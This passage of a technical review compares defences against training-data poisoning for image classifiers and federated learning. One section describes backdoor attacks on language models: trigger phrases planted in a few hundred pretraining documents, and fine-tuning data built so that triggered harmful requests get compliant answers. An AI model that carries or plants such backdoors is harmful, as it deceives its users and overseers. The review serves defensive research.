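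These estimates are rough, since a change of 0.01 in accuracy changes them by six poisons in every 100. The formula for F1 is misprinted, since it could never give a value above 0.25.

The scores for GAN-made poison do not fit the same interpretation. With 20% trusted data, De-Pois had an accuracy of 0.783 and a recall of 0.711 on that attack. If "positive" meant clean, De-Pois would have had to catch 114 poisoned images out of 100, which is impossible. If "positive" meant poisoned, F1 would be about 0.52, well below the published 0.703. The test may have used a different mix of images, or the published figures may contain an error, so these scores do not give a reliable miss rate.

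Deep k-NN missed about a fifth of the poisons in Chen and colleagues' test, but it removed all 510 when Peri and colleagues tested it against the same attack. Poisons made up 1% of the images in Peri and colleagues' test (five among 500) and one in six in Chen and colleagues'. At the higher rate, the whole of CIFAR-10 would have 10,000 poisons labelled "ship" aimed at a class of 5,000 frogs, so clean images might no longer outvote poisons among the nearest neighbours.

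A filter that misses half the poisons may still stop more than half the attacks. In the experiment by Peri and colleagues, random removal caught 9% of the poisons but stopped 33% of the attacks. At that rate, about 38% of the five-poison collections would lose at least one poison by chance, so losing a single poison seems to have stopped most of these attacks. A filter that has a 53% chance of catching each poison would catch at least one of five 98% of the time.

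That estimate assumes that the filter catches each poison independently of the others. Poisons made for the same target may resemble one another, in which case the filter could miss the whole group. An attacker can also add more poisons than the attack needs.

### Most discarded examples are clean

Suppose a collection of 50,000 images contains 50 poisons and the filter catches them all. The defender also discards about 300 clean images at deep k-NN's lower false-removal rate of 0.6%, or about 1,250 at the 2.5% expected of De-Pois. Poisons make up about 14% of the discarded images with deep k-NN and 4% with De-Pois.

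This share depends strongly on how much poison there is:

| Poisons among 50,000 images, all caught | Share of discarded images that are poison, at 0.6% false removal | At 2.5% false removal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 50 | 14% | 4% |
| 500 | 63% | 29% |
| 5,000 | 95% | 82% |

A defender who cleans every dataset as a precaution loses clean images even when nobody has attacked. Losing 0.6% of ordinary images may have an effect too small to measure, but the discarded images tend to be unusual ones. At the 4.3% false-removal rate in the second deep k-NN experiment, the defender would discard about 2,150 clean images, or 43 for every poisoned one.

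People could recover some of the discarded images by checking them. At 30 seconds an image, 350 images would take about three hours and 1,300 about eleven. This is safer when the attack changes labels, because reviewers can often see that an airplane labelled "frog" is wrong. They miss most clean-label poisons, so if they restore every image that looks normal, they will put much of that poison back.

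### Computing time and tuning

A neighbour vote passes each image through a feature network once, then compares every image with every other. For 50,000 images, that is about 1.25 billion comparisons. The smaller DINOv2 network that Dey and Islam used has 22 million weights and describes each image with 384 numbers, so a modern graphics card can finish the comparisons quickly. But ten times as many images need 100 times as many comparisons, so very large collections require approximate search.

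De-Pois, by contrast, takes about 30 hours to train for CIFAR-10 but only seconds to score the data. Training is much faster on small tables. At the published rates, it would take about a minute for the two-dimensional points and seven minutes for the house sales.

Purification also requires a trained generative model, although one model can serve many datasets. Even the fast *PUREVQ-GAN* got its best results from a model with 300 million weights.

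The methods also differ in how much a defender has to tune. Deep k-NN needs only a suitable feature network and a value of k, which the defender can base on the class sizes. Relabelling also needs a threshold η. De-Pois needs a threshold, plus designs and training settings for two GANs and an authenticator. For purifiers that work in steps, the best number of steps depends on the strength of an attack that the defender hasn't seen.

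A small k gives a defender only a coarse ranking of examples by suspicion, since 20 neighbours allow only 21 possible scores. In Dey and Islam's truck-to-deer test, 396 images tied for the highest score because none of each image's 20 neighbours shared its label. A defender who wanted to delete only the 200 most suspicious images would have had to choose among them arbitrarily.

For image data with suspect labels, a sensible first step is to discard examples using a nearest-neighbour vote on features from a public network. If the labels are reliable but strangers supplied the images, purification protects against more of the known attacks. De-Pois best suits a defender who has thousands of trusted examples and expects false labels that might reinforce one another in a vote. Its advantage in that case has not yet been tested on photographs.

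### Training text without class labels

Language models first learn by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in large collections of text. The documents have no labels such as "airplane" or "frog", so neither relabelling nor deep k-NN can run as designed. A critic could score each document without a label, but the score would only show whether the text looked typical.

Souly and colleagues studied how much poisoned data it takes to compromise such training. They trained 72 models from scratch on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each one had ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained the trigger.

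The attack worked on models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

The base-rate problem gets worse as models grow because the number of poisons stays nearly constant while the training set gets larger. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each. If the clean documents were about the same length, the 600-million-parameter model trained on about 7 million documents and the 13-billion-parameter model on about 155 million. A filter that caught every poison but also removed 0.6% of clean documents would discard about 170 clean documents per poison for the smaller model and 3,700 for the larger one.

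An imperfect filter could still stop an attack of a fixed size. Catching 60% of 250 poisoned documents would leave 100, which was too few for the attack to work in these experiments. But an attacker who expected a filter to catch 80% could submit 1,250 documents so that 250 got through. That may not be much harder for someone who can already publish text on many web pages.

The gibberish in these documents should be fairly easy to detect, because a language model assigns very low probability to random tokens. Souly and colleagues caution that real data contain many anomalies, so flagging improbable text can produce false alarms. Their other attack, which trained models to switch from English to German after a trigger, would be harder to catch this way. In its documents, the trigger was followed by ordinary German, so a filter that scored each passage separately might miss them.

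Later training may also weaken a backdoor. In these experiments, further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching attack, and the backdoors from pretraining did not survive later training to follow instructions. Other research has found backdoors that do survive such training, particularly in larger models, although those backdoors were not inserted during pretraining.

Neighbour voting could help clean fine-tuning data, where each example pairs a request with a response. A defender could label each response "refused" or "complied". A poisoned example with a harmful request and a compliant answer would then stand out among similar requests that the model should refuse.

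A nearest-neighbour vote could fail on the fine-tuning data used by Souly and colleagues. For every harmful request with a trigger and a compliant answer, they included one with no trigger and a refusal. A neighbourhood of harmful requests would therefore be split about evenly between "complied" and "refused", and if the trigger grouped the poisoned requests together in feature space, "complied" could win the vote. The vote would be more likely to work in a dataset with many more refusals than poisoned examples, but they did not test one.

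## Why neither method transfers cleanly to federated learning

Every cleaning method so far assumes that the defender holds all the training examples and trains only on those that pass. Neither assumption holds in federated learning, where many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train one model together. Each client keeps its own data and sends only model updates to a central server, usually for privacy. Nobody can compare an image on one phone with the images on another, and only the client knows which examples it trained on.

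### One round of federated averaging

The standard procedure, federated averaging, repeats four steps:

1. The server sends the current weights w to a random selection of clients.
2. Each selected client i trains the model on its own dataset Dᵢ, which changes the weights to wᵢ.
3. The client sends wᵢ back to the server.
4. The server averages the returned weights, counting each client in proportion to |Dᵢ|, its number of examples:

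w_new = Σ |Dᵢ| wᵢ / Σ |Dᵢ|.

If one client has 600 images and another has 200, the larger client's weights count for three quarters of the average.

Zafar, Teixeira and Toor (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Using Generative Adversarial Networks*, ran federated learning with 100 clients for 200 rounds. Ten clients took part in each round, and each made ten passes over its own data, which averaged 500 images on CIFAR-10. Each round, the server received ten sets of about 11 million weights, but no images or labels.

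Clients usually hold different mixes of classes or inputs, which researchers call non-IID data. For example, one phone might hold mostly cat pictures and another mostly food pictures. Zafar and colleagues simulated this by dividing each class among the clients at random, with a parameter α controlling how evenly it is divided. At α = 100, all clients have nearly the same mix. At α = 0.1, each class is about as concentrated as if ten of the 100 clients shared it equally, so a client may have many frogs and hardly any airplanes.

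Some systems also hide individual updates from the server. In secure aggregation, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. If two clients hold the values 3 and 5 and agree on 100, they send 103 and −95. The server can compute the sum, 8, but can't recover either original value. This protects the clients' privacy, since weights can reveal something about the data used to train them. It also prevents the server from running any ordinary test on a single client's update, including every server-side test described below. *FedFG* (2026) cites several attempts to combine such privacy with protection against malicious clients.

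An attacker who controls a client can poison its data and then train normally, or can alter the weights directly, which is called model poisoning. Data cleaning cannot stop model poisoning. The survey *On the Security & Privacy in Federated Learning* (2021) calls it the more powerful and more popular option, and notes that researchers had so far used GANs only against it. But *A GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack Against Federated Learning Systems and Its Countermeasure* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2024) argues that data poisoning deserves more study because it is generally harder for the server to detect.

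### Cleaning the data on each client

Each client could run a neighbour vote on its own data before training, but a malicious client would skip this step and the server could not detect this. Such cleaning can therefore help only honest clients that have collected bad examples by accident, such as a phone whose owner saved poisoned pictures from the web.

Honest clients can also lose good data this way. Suppose a client has 60 cats and 3 dogs, all correctly labelled, and runs deep k-NN with k = 5. Each dog has only two other dogs as possible neighbours, so at least three of its five neighbours are cats. The client discards all three dogs, however good the features are. Relabelling by simple majority would mislabel them as cats. The three dogs can survive only if k is at most 4, by the same vote count as in central training.

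If 100 clients each hold 60 cats and 3 dogs, the combined data include 300 dogs. In a good feature space, most of those dogs would have other dogs as neighbours and would pass a vote of five. If each client cleans its own data instead, all 300 are removed.

Duplicating the examples of small classes, as Peri and colleagues do, only partly solves this. The client would keep 20 copies of each dog and set k to 60. If one dog looked unlike the other two, its 60 nearest neighbours would be 19 copies of itself and 41 cats, so the client would still discard it.

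A local vote can also miss every error in a completely mislabelled dataset. If a client has labelled all its cats "dog", each image has the same label as its neighbours, so the vote is unanimous. The correctly labelled cats needed to reveal the error are on other clients. A larger k or better features can't help without an outside reference.

De-Pois needs more trusted data than a small client has. For a client with 500 CIFAR-10 images, its default trusted set would be 100 images, or about ten per class, and De-Pois did not work well even with 2,500. If a client has only two or three classes, its critic also cannot learn what the other classes look like.

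The global model can supply some of the missing outside knowledge. Sun and colleagues describe a method in which each client uses it to identify wrong labels in its own data, and a generator then helps the client learn from the mislabelled examples. A client whose cats are all labelled "dog" could discover the mistake this way if other clients had already trained the model on correctly labelled cats. However, the check is unreliable early in training, when the global model is still inaccurate, it passes on any errors that poisoned data has already introduced into the model, and a malicious client can ignore it.

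### Sending features to the server

Clients could restore a vote over the combined data by sending the server a feature vector and a label for every image. The 300 dog images could then support one another's labels. This would need little extra bandwidth. The smaller DINOv2 network produces 384 numbers per image, so the vectors for 500 images take up less than 2% of the space of the weights that a client already sends.

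Sharing labels and feature vectors with the server would reduce clients' privacy. The server would learn how many examples of each class a client holds, and for a hospital the diagnosis on the label may be the most sensitive part of the record. Feature vectors also carry information about the picture, so the server could search for images that match them, much as a feature-collision attacker does. "Poison Frogs!" shows that a matching image need not look like the original, although a generative model could narrow the search to natural-looking pictures.

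The features must also come from one shared network. If each client used the network it had just trained, ten passes over different data would have moved the features in different directions, and distances between features from different clients would mean little. This gets worse as the clients' data differ more. The global model from the previous round would give all clients comparable features, but poison from earlier rounds may have shaped it. A public network such as DINOv2 avoids that risk.

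A harder problem is that the server can't check that a client trained on the examples it described. A malicious client can send the features of 500 clean images, pass every vote, and train on 500 poisoned ones. In central training, the defender trains on the same files that passed the filter. The server would need secure hardware on the client or a cryptographic proof of training to get the same assurance.

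### When the neighbours are clients

The server cannot see the training examples, so most server-side defences compare the updates. Sun and colleagues list several, including LoMar, which combines a nearest-neighbour method with an estimate of how densely the updates are packed. Another approach, nearest-neighbour mixing, averages each update with those closest to it. A rule called Krum then selects the update nearest to the majority.

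These methods compare each update with its neighbours but don't use a label vote. An update has no label to check against its neighbours' labels, so the test can only measure whether its position is unusual. The methods are more like the anomaly detectors that Koh and colleagues defeated than like deep k-NN.

The decision to accept or reject an update also applies to all of a client's data. If 25 of a client's 500 images have wrong labels, rejecting the update loses the 475 correctly labelled images, and accepting it keeps the 25 errors.

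Tests of this kind can work well against crude label flipping when clients' data are alike. Sun and colleagues flipped every label "6" to "0" on four of 20 clients, using Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images in ten classes. Their defence, Model Consistency-Based Defense (MCD), collects each client's models over 80 rounds and reduces each model to a point in two dimensions. For each client, it then calculates the centre c of these points and their average distance d from the centre, called the footprint. The client's abnormality is

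h = λ₁ · ‖c − c₀‖ / d₀ + λ₂ · |d₀ − d|,

where c₀ and d₀ are the same measurements for a baseline group. The group consists of at least one client that the server trusts completely, together with others that resemble it. The server can fill the trusted role itself by training a local model.

One malicious client had its centre at (21.87, −0.58) and a footprint of 3.07, compared with a baseline centre of (−5.31, −0.62) and a baseline footprint of 3.32. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 2, its score is h ≈ 27.18/3.32 + 2 × 0.25 ≈ 8.7. The four malicious clients scored between 8.2 and 9.1, and the 16 honest ones between 0.7 and 4.2.

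MCD removes clients whose score exceeds a chosen multiple of the median. The median here was about 2.3, so a multiple of 2 would remove exactly the four malicious clients, but a multiple of 1.5 would also remove an honest one. MCD completely excludes any client it flags, so such a mistake loses all of that client's later contributions.

The images in this test were evenly distributed. When honest clients hold different classes, their updates spread out too, and a client with only cats and dogs may look as abnormal as an attacker. Zafar and colleagues cite a theorem about rules for combining updates that treat all clients alike. If ε is the share of malicious clients and ρ² bounds the squared distance between any two honest updates, no such rule can guarantee an expected squared error below ερ². Doubling the distances between honest clients quadruples this limit. An attacker can hide among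 honest clients that differ widely, because a rule that removed every unusual update would also remove many honest ones.

Random selection adds another difficulty, because even a minority of attackers will sometimes make up at least half of the clients in a round. A test that treats the majority as honest then uses the wrong reference. If 30 of 100 clients are malicious and each round selects ten at random, this happens in about 14% of rounds, or 28 out of 200. With 20 malicious clients it happens in about five of the 200 rounds, and with ten in hardly any.

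The results from Zafar and colleagues partly fit this pattern. With evenly distributed data and label-flipping attackers, nearest-neighbour mixing with Krum achieved 95% accuracy on handwritten digits (MNIST) when 20 clients were malicious, but only 11% when 30 were. On CIFAR-10 it still reached 84% with 30, so the make-up of a round only partly explains the results.

Their label-flipping attack also did more than poison data. Each malicious client shifted every label to the next class, trained on the result, and then multiplied its update by 4. In a round of ten clients, three malicious updates therefore carry as much weight as 12 ordinary ones, against seven honest updates. With 30% malicious clients and plain averaging, this attack reduced accuracy on Fashion-MNIST to 10%, no better than guessing. When Sun and colleagues had 30% of clients flip one class without multiplying their updates,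 accuracy fell only from 88.0% to 85.5%. The two attacks also differ in how many labels they change, but the comparison suggests that averaging dilutes ordinary data poisoning considerably.

### Testing each client's model on generated data

The server can test each client's model instead of comparing clients with one another. It needs test data for this, which a GAN might supply. *Detecting and mitigating poisoning attacks in federated learning using generative adversarial networks* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a defence that generates "auditing" data during training and removes clients whose models are inaccurate on it. The same team's similar 2019 method, PDGAN, reconstructs training data from the clients' updates, measures every client's accuracy on the reconstruction, and drops any client below a set threshold from that round. Zhao and colleagues report that, on MNIST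 and Fashion-MNIST, their defence detects and mitigates the attack.

The better the reconstruction, the more the server learns about the private data that federated learning was supposed to protect. Zafar and colleagues also object that this defence still depends on outside data to train the GAN. Their own method, the strongest case for using a GAN in federated learning, removes that requirement. In each round, the server does the following:

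1. It sends the global model to ten clients, which train it on their own data.
2. Meanwhile, it trains a generator to produce images that the old global model assigns to chosen classes.
3. It generates the same number of synthetic images for every class.
4. It measures each returned model's accuracy or loss on these images.
5. It rejects the models that score badly and averages the rest.

The generator G minimizes

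E[ℓ(M(G(z | y)), y)],

where M is the global model, y is a randomly chosen class, z is random noise and ℓ is the usual classification loss. M takes the place of the discriminator but does not change while G trains, and no real images are involved. Although Zafar and colleagues call this a conditional GAN, the two networks no longer compete. The synthetic images need not look like anything to a person. They are meant to spread across the regions that the model assigns to each class, so that a change in its decision boundaries shows up as errors.

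Zafar and colleagues compared three ways of deciding which models to reject. A fixed threshold rejects every model below a set score. The clustered filter divides the models into two groups by score and keeps the group with the best client. The adaptive filter keeps every model that scores above the average. If seven honest models score 93% and three malicious ones score 10%, the average is about 68%, so the adaptive filter keeps only the honest ones.

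With no attackers, the average score falls in the middle of the honest scores, so the adaptive filter always rejects some honest updates. On evenly distributed data, it rejected 21% of honest updates on MNIST, 26% on Fashion-MNIST and 40% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy barely dropped, because the remaining clients held similar data.

The fixed threshold worked on MNIST but accepted only 3% of honest updates on CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell to 56%, compared with 88% for the other two filters. De-Pois sets its threshold from the scores of clean data, but the server can't do the same unless it can already identify some honest clients.

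The four attacks were amplified label flipping, adding random noise to the updates, reversing their signs, and designing updates to oppose the honest average. Between 10% and 30% of clients were malicious. When the data were evenly distributed, the adaptive filter caught essentially every malicious update and kept accuracy at 99% on MNIST, 88–89% on Fashion-MNIST and 87–88% on CIFAR-10. With 30% malicious clients, accuracy on MNIST fell to 10% or 11% under every attack for all the older rules compared.

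These results held up with moderately uneven data (α = 1), where the adaptive filter still reached 85–87% on CIFAR-10. Unlike methods that compare clients with one another, this one doesn't need an honest majority in each round. If six of ten clients are malicious and score badly on the synthetic images, the four honest ones still score above the average.

### What happens when clients' data differ greatly

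At α = 0.1, the results are much less consistent. The following table shows accuracy in per cent when 30% of clients flip labels. Label flipping is the only one of the four attacks that involves poisoned data. The geometric median is an older rule that replaces the average with a point less sensitive to outliers.

| Defence | MNIST, even | Fashion-MNIST, even | CIFAR-10, even | MNIST, very uneven | Fashion-MNIST, very uneven | CIFAR-10, very uneven |
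|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 11 | 10 | 60 | 10 | 10 | 33 |
| Geometric median | 11 | 10 | 86 | 98 | 80 | 42 |
| Neighbour mixing with Krum | 11 | 10 | 84 | 97 | 72 | 60 |
| Generated data, adaptive filter | 99 | 89 | 87 | 11 | 10 | 62 |
| Generated data, clustered filter | 99 | 89 | 87 | 11 | 10 | 49 |

With very uneven data, both generated-data filters failed on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where the older rules did well. The reverse was true with even data. Zafar and colleagues do not report how much results vary between runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The MNIST figures for the older rules seem to suggest that uneven data makes label flipping easier to withstand, which it normally would not.

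The generated-data filters did better against the other attacks. With 30% malicious clients and very uneven data, the adaptive filter kept MNIST accuracy at 91–98% under all three attacks that alter updates directly, while accuracy with the older rules fell to about 10%. It also outperformed the older rules against these attacks on CIFAR-10, although reversing the signs of updates reduced its accuracy to 41%.

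Zafar and colleagues report that their adaptive filter reached 10% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, both with no attack and in 11 of the 12 attacks. This contradicts their claim that the filter preserves high accuracy even with very uneven data. Plain averaging without an attack reached 85%. The filter had rejected 64% of the honest updates.

One likely cause is that the synthetic images include every class equally, while a client's data may include only two or three. After ten passes over its own data, that client's model may have lost some accuracy on the other classes, in which case it will score badly even if nobody has attacked it.

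The source of the labels may add to this. Each synthetic image is labelled with the class that the old global model was trained to give it, so a client that returns the old model unchanged would score almost perfectly, while one that has learned something new may score worse. Early in training, when the old model is little better than guessing, the filter could therefore favour the clients that have learned least and leave the model stuck at 10%. Zafar and colleagues did not test this explanation.

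Good detection was not always enough either. On very uneven MNIST data, the adaptive filter caught 88% of the label-flipping updates, yet accuracy still fell to 11%. An average of three malicious clients per round would have sent about 600 malicious updates over 200 rounds. The filter would have missed about 72 of them, each multiplied by 4.

### What the generated-data method needs from the global model

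The method assumes that the previous global model is a good reference. An attacker who moved a decision boundary slightly in each round might stay above the average score, and the next generator would then learn the shifted boundary as correct. Zafar and colleagues assume the attacker knows the defence, but leave tests against attackers who adapt to it for future work.

They also did not test backdoors or other attacks meant to cause one specific error. A model with a backdoor may score well on synthetic images that don't contain the trigger, and a model that misclassifies a single airplane may score well too. The method is therefore untested against the clean-label attacks that deep k-NN was designed to stop.

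The generator needs retraining in every round because the global model keeps changing. The 2021 survey listed continuous retraining as a drawback of GAN defences. Zafar and colleagues found that the number of training steps was highest at the start and fell as the global model settled. It fell more slowly when clients' data differed.

The method protects privacy better than reconstructing clients' data, since the generator learns only from a model that the server already has, but the protection is incomplete. Sun and colleagues cite an attack that starts a GAN from the global model to extract private features of clients' data. The server must also still examine each client's update, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent.

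Generated data can therefore be used in federated learning to test models. But the server scores each client's model, whereas De-Pois scores each suspect example. This means the server cannot identify which images were poisoned, remove them, or correct their labels, so an honest client with some bad data gets no help in cleaning it.

### Clients that use GANs to make poison

Attackers can run a GAN on the client, where no one else can inspect its output. VagueGAN, the attack that Sun and colleagues designed, trains a conditional GAN on a malicious client's own data, then replaces it all with an equal number of blurry, noisy images. The client trains normally on these images and sends in an update that looks much like an honest one, because the images keep the broad statistics of the originals.

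A setting κ between 0 and 1 is supposed to limit the generator. Wherever the ordinary GAN objective uses the discriminator's output D, VagueGAN uses (1 + κ)D. Sun and colleagues conclude that the generator's best result is then a distribution

p_g(x) = [(1 − κ)/(1 + κ)] · p_data(x).

This equation can't be right unless κ = 0, because both sides are probability distributions and must add up to 1. In theory, the discriminator can cancel the change by shrinking its outputs by a factor of 1 + κ, and the best generator still copies the real data exactly. In the experiments, a larger κ did make the attack more damaging and easier to detect, so the effect must come from how training proceeds. Sun and colleagues also stop training early, typically after 400 to 600 passes, before the images become clear.

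VagueGAN did modest damage in a test with 60 clients, 30% of them malicious. It reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy from 76.3% to 71.9% on evenly distributed data and from 73.6% to 67.8% on unevenly distributed data. Simple label flipping reduced accuracy to 72.9% and 68.8%, respectively. VagueGAN's advantage is that its malicious clients are harder to distinguish from honest ones. In a two-dimensional plot of the updates, label-flipping clients formed a separate group, while VagueGAN clients lay close to the honest clients.

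The footprint in MCD is designed to catch malicious clients that train on the same generated images in every round. Such a client's models resemble one another more closely than an honest client's do, so their points cluster in a smaller area and the footprint is unusually small, even if the centre looks normal.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this works only if the attacker keeps using the same GAN. An attacker who varied the GAN or its settings between rounds could widen the footprint. The first check comes after 80 rounds, and malicious clients can influence the model until then. The server also needs a baseline client that it knows is honest and whose data are typical of the other clients. This requirement is much like needing a trusted set, and it is harder to meet when no client's data are typical.

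The journal version, *A Model Consistency-Based Countermeasure to GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2026), adds CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet to the three original datasets. It reports that MCD identifies poisoned data better than existing defences, particularly when a GAN made the poison. *Enhancing Federated Learning Security* (Nowroozi, Habibi and colleagues, 2026) also uses clustering against GAN-made poison.

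Attacks have also continued to improve. *PoiCGAN* (2026) describes a targeted attack that alters images and labels together. It succeeded 56.5% of the time against FLAME, a defence built to stop backdoors in federated learning.
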